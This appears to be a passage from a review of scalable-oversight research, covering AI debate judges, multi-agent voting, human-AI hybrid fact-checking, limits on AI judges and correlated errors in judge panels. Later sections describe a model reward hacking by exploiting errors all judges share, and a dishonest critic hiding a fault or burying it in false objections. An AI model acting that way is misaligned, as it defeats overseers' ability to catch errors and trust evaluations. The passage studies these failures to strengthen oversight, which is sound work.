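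In every pairing, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage can't explain why debate helped only three of the judges. Debate helped when the critic classified the answers better than the judge did alone, and when the judge tested the critic's claims.

One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposed program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, it learned the correct limit, traced the case n = 3 and s = 3, found that no total below 5 is possible, and rejected the program. In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed at n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection, wrongly claiming that the program handled this case separately.

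Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The first version encouraged skepticism and made the judge reject many correct answers. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing shrank but remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy, but an overseer could also accept the critic's verdict directly. If the critic is the better classifier, this might be more accurate than asking the weaker judge to decide. Overseers use a judge because they don't trust the critic, so it would be useful to know how much the judge's checking raises or lowers accuracy.

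Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that every oversight method should have to beat simply deferring to the AI. In their first experiment, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of two-choice questions correctly, while people who could talk to it got 69%. People who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After researching the questions online, they became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Research guidance written by GPT-4 did not help overall.

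Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they hadn't talked to the model. They may have answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they know. This evidence is only suggestive, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard.

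### Discussion compared with a plain vote

In *multi-agent debate*, agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and vote at the end. There is no outside judge, and no agent has to take the opposing side. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much the discussion contributes by also counting the votes before it began.

The tests used five agents and two small models that are now old. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% over seven benchmarks, a vote on the agents' first answers averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the single agent averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4%, and the best form of debate 69.9%.

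Qwen's result depends heavily on one benchmark, simple arithmetic. There, the vote was right 99% of the time before discussion and 67% after three rounds, so agents must have abandoned many correct answers. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and the best form of debate 73.4%. Discussion didn't reliably help Qwen, but its best form did no harm on average outside arithmetic. For Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points without arithmetic.

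Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats the answers it reads as votes and adds them to those it already has in mind:

new belief = (correct votes in mind + correct votes read) / (all votes in mind + all votes read)

Suppose an agent starts with ten votes in mind, six of them correct, so that it gives the correct answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief. On average three are correct, so its belief stays at (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 60%. In a particular discussion, all five might be correct, which would raise its belief to 73%, or only one might be, which would lower it to 47%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

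In this model, discussion doesn't raise the average belief in the correct answer because the agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. It would rise if good arguments persuaded agents more often than bad ones. The theorem assumes that truth has no advantage in a discussion, so it can't be evidence for that claim. But the average accuracy of the small models tested stayed roughly flat from one round to the next, which suggests that reasons had little effect on them.

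Discussion can make the final vote worse even when it leaves each agent's accuracy unchanged. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes them all agree but each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

Choi and colleagues improved debate by telling agents to keep any answer that matched the majority. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 75.2%, still below the plain vote. In another test, they used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, and the average rose to 82.9%. Part of that increase came from higher coverage, since each round gives every agent another chance to find the right answer. The agents often found the right answer but couldn't tell that they should keep it.

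As in the human experiments on estimating numbers, it makes sense to record the AIs' independent judgments before any discussion. An overseer can then count the first answers as votes and use the discussion to find specific objections worth testing.

### Combining human and AI verdicts

People and AI may make different mistakes. If so, an overseer can use the judgment of whichever is more likely to be right in each case. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues call this *hybridization* when the two judge separately. Hybridization addresses one of AISI's questions, which is how developers should use confidence when they combine ratings.

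Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested hybridization on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine checked each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common verdict across those runs, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority verdict of human raters for the other 280 sentences.

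| Who decides | All sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People without help | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but more accurate on the sentences where the AI's own judgments conflicted. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but a range of other thresholds also did better than the AI alone.

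Showing individual raters search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were even more accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them arguments for both verdicts, in a one-turn debate, made no significant difference.

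The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because the researchers collected those ratings later, when many raters had more practice. In a separate test where people rated with and without evidence over the same period, the evidence raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from about 69% to 73%. By a third round, people without help had improved so much that the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. In that round, hybridization without any help reached 90.3% accuracy.

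A reader of Bridgers and colleagues' summary objected that if an AI could predict a human committee's verdict, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate.

### How many true labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much of that human checking a judge can replace. Suppose an overseer wants to know how often a new model is right. True labels, such as expert verdicts, are scarce, while an AI judge can grade any number of answers. The overseer can correct for the judge's bias by comparing it with the experts on the answers both have graded:

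estimated accuracy = average judge grade + average of (true grade − judge grade) on the labelled answers

When an AI judge's grades supplement true labels, the number of true labels saved depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's grades and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method based on the same random samples can make n true labels more informative than n/(1 − ρ²) true labels would be alone. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades and is right at least half the time, so such a judge can save at most half of the true labels.

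Suppose the model is right on 90 of every 100 answers, and the judge grades 90% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. The judge rejects nine of the ten wrong answers but also nine of the 90 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its grades and the true labels (ρ²) is 0.39, so 1,000 true labels together with unlimited judge grades are worth about 1,640 true labels.

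A weak judge can also rank strong models in the wrong order. If several models are right whenever the judge is right, the best of them will disagree with the judge most often, because it is right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong. A judge that grades models against its own answers will then give the best model the lowest score.

In tests with models from 2024, AI judges could reduce the number of true labels needed by less than half, except when strong judges graded much weaker models. This limit concerns estimates of a model's average accuracy, not the search for individual errors, and it doesn't apply where checking is much easier than doing the task. It applies to panels as well as single judges, so pooling can get past it only by making the panel more accurate than the model. For one standard way of correcting the judge's bias, a more general result raises the limit on how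 many labels each true label can be worth from 2 to 2/ε, when the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. If a panel made half as many mistakes as the model, each true label could be worth up to four used without the panel.

Weak judges may be more useful in training. Goel and colleagues examined experiments with 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar, probably because each knew things the other didn't. The growing similarity of mistakes among capable models is therefore a concern for training as well as judging.

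### Selection pressure on a panel

Most of these tests measured judges on answers that had not been optimized for the judges' scores. When an overseer uses a panel's scores to select outputs or train a model, outputs that the panel overrates have an advantage. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) analysed which errors remain after averaging the panel's scores.

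In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error on an answer has two independent parts. One part, c, is the same for every judge, as when all of them overrate a confident tone. The other, u, is different for each judge. For a panel of J judges,

variance of the panel's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Disagreement here is the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. Adding judges reduces the part of the panel's error that differs between judges, but not the part they share, which does not affect the disagreement.

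If nine judges have no shared error and an individual error variance of 9, the panel's error has a variance of 1 and the average disagreement is 8. If nine other judges have a shared error variance of 9 and an individual variance of 0.9, the average disagreement is only 0.8, but the panel's error has a variance of 9.1. An overseer who trusts panels that agree would choose the second panel, which is much less accurate.

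More data from the same judges can't reveal a bias they all share. If every judge gives extra points for a confident tone, their scores look exactly as they would if confident answers were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so the overseer needs outside evidence, such as test results. A single stronger judge is an imperfect standard, because its random mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. Comparing the panel with two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact test and a separate judge, removes this distortion.

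Selection makes shared errors more harmful. When the panel picks the highest-scoring of K answers, its score for that answer exceeds the true quality by at most √(2v × ln K) on average. This assumes that the panel's errors have variance v and no extreme outliers, and it leaves aside any bias that applies equally to every answer. The table gives this limit when each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. It uses the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured for right-or-wrong verdicts, but only as an illustration.

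| Panel | Best of 100 answers | Best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.39 | 2.05 | 2.90 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.39 | 1.90 | 2.68 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, adding any number of judges beyond nine helps less than searching through more answers hurts. The limits grow slowly with the size of the search, but this is only partly reassuring because training changes the model in response to the judges' scores. The formula then holds only if the judges remain as accurate on the new answers as on the old ones. A model that has found a way to get high scores from all the judges will produce more of the answers they misjudge.

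Earlier experiments cited by Afrin and Shihab fit this account. Averaging several reward models often reduced the harm from optimizing against them, especially when the models already differed before they were trained to predict people's preferences. But optimization could still exploit faults that all the models missed. In another study, labelling the responses on which reward models disagreed most was no better than labelling responses at random.

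Disagreement can still show where a judge is unsure, as it did for Jain and colleagues, but even there it missed most of the AI's errors. Their figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 111 of the 280 uncertain sentences and about 125 of the 1,638 where it was confident.

### Independent errors or one honest objection

Averaging reward models and taking a vote of AI judges both work only if the models' errors are at least partly independent. Hybridization depends more on people being right where the AI is unsure than on the AI's 50 runs having independent errors. Training a model on a weaker model's labels also works better when the two models make different mistakes.

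Critique and debate can work with less independence among the AI judgments, because they need only one critic to notice and report the fault and an overseer who can confirm it.

A critic must be honest as well as skilled. A dishonest critic could help a wrong answer pass by not mentioning the fault, or by hiding it among so many false objections that the overseer gives up checking. Debate is meant to discourage silence by rewarding the critic for exposing errors, but Elasky and colleagues did not train their models this way, so their results don't show whether such a reward would keep critics honest.

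Some conclusions rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, like the ten safety papers in the example from Bowkis and colleagues, so a single counterexample can't refute them. One honest critic could point out the assumption that all ten share. To decide how strongly the papers together support the conclusion, the overseer would still need to know how correlated the papers' errors are.
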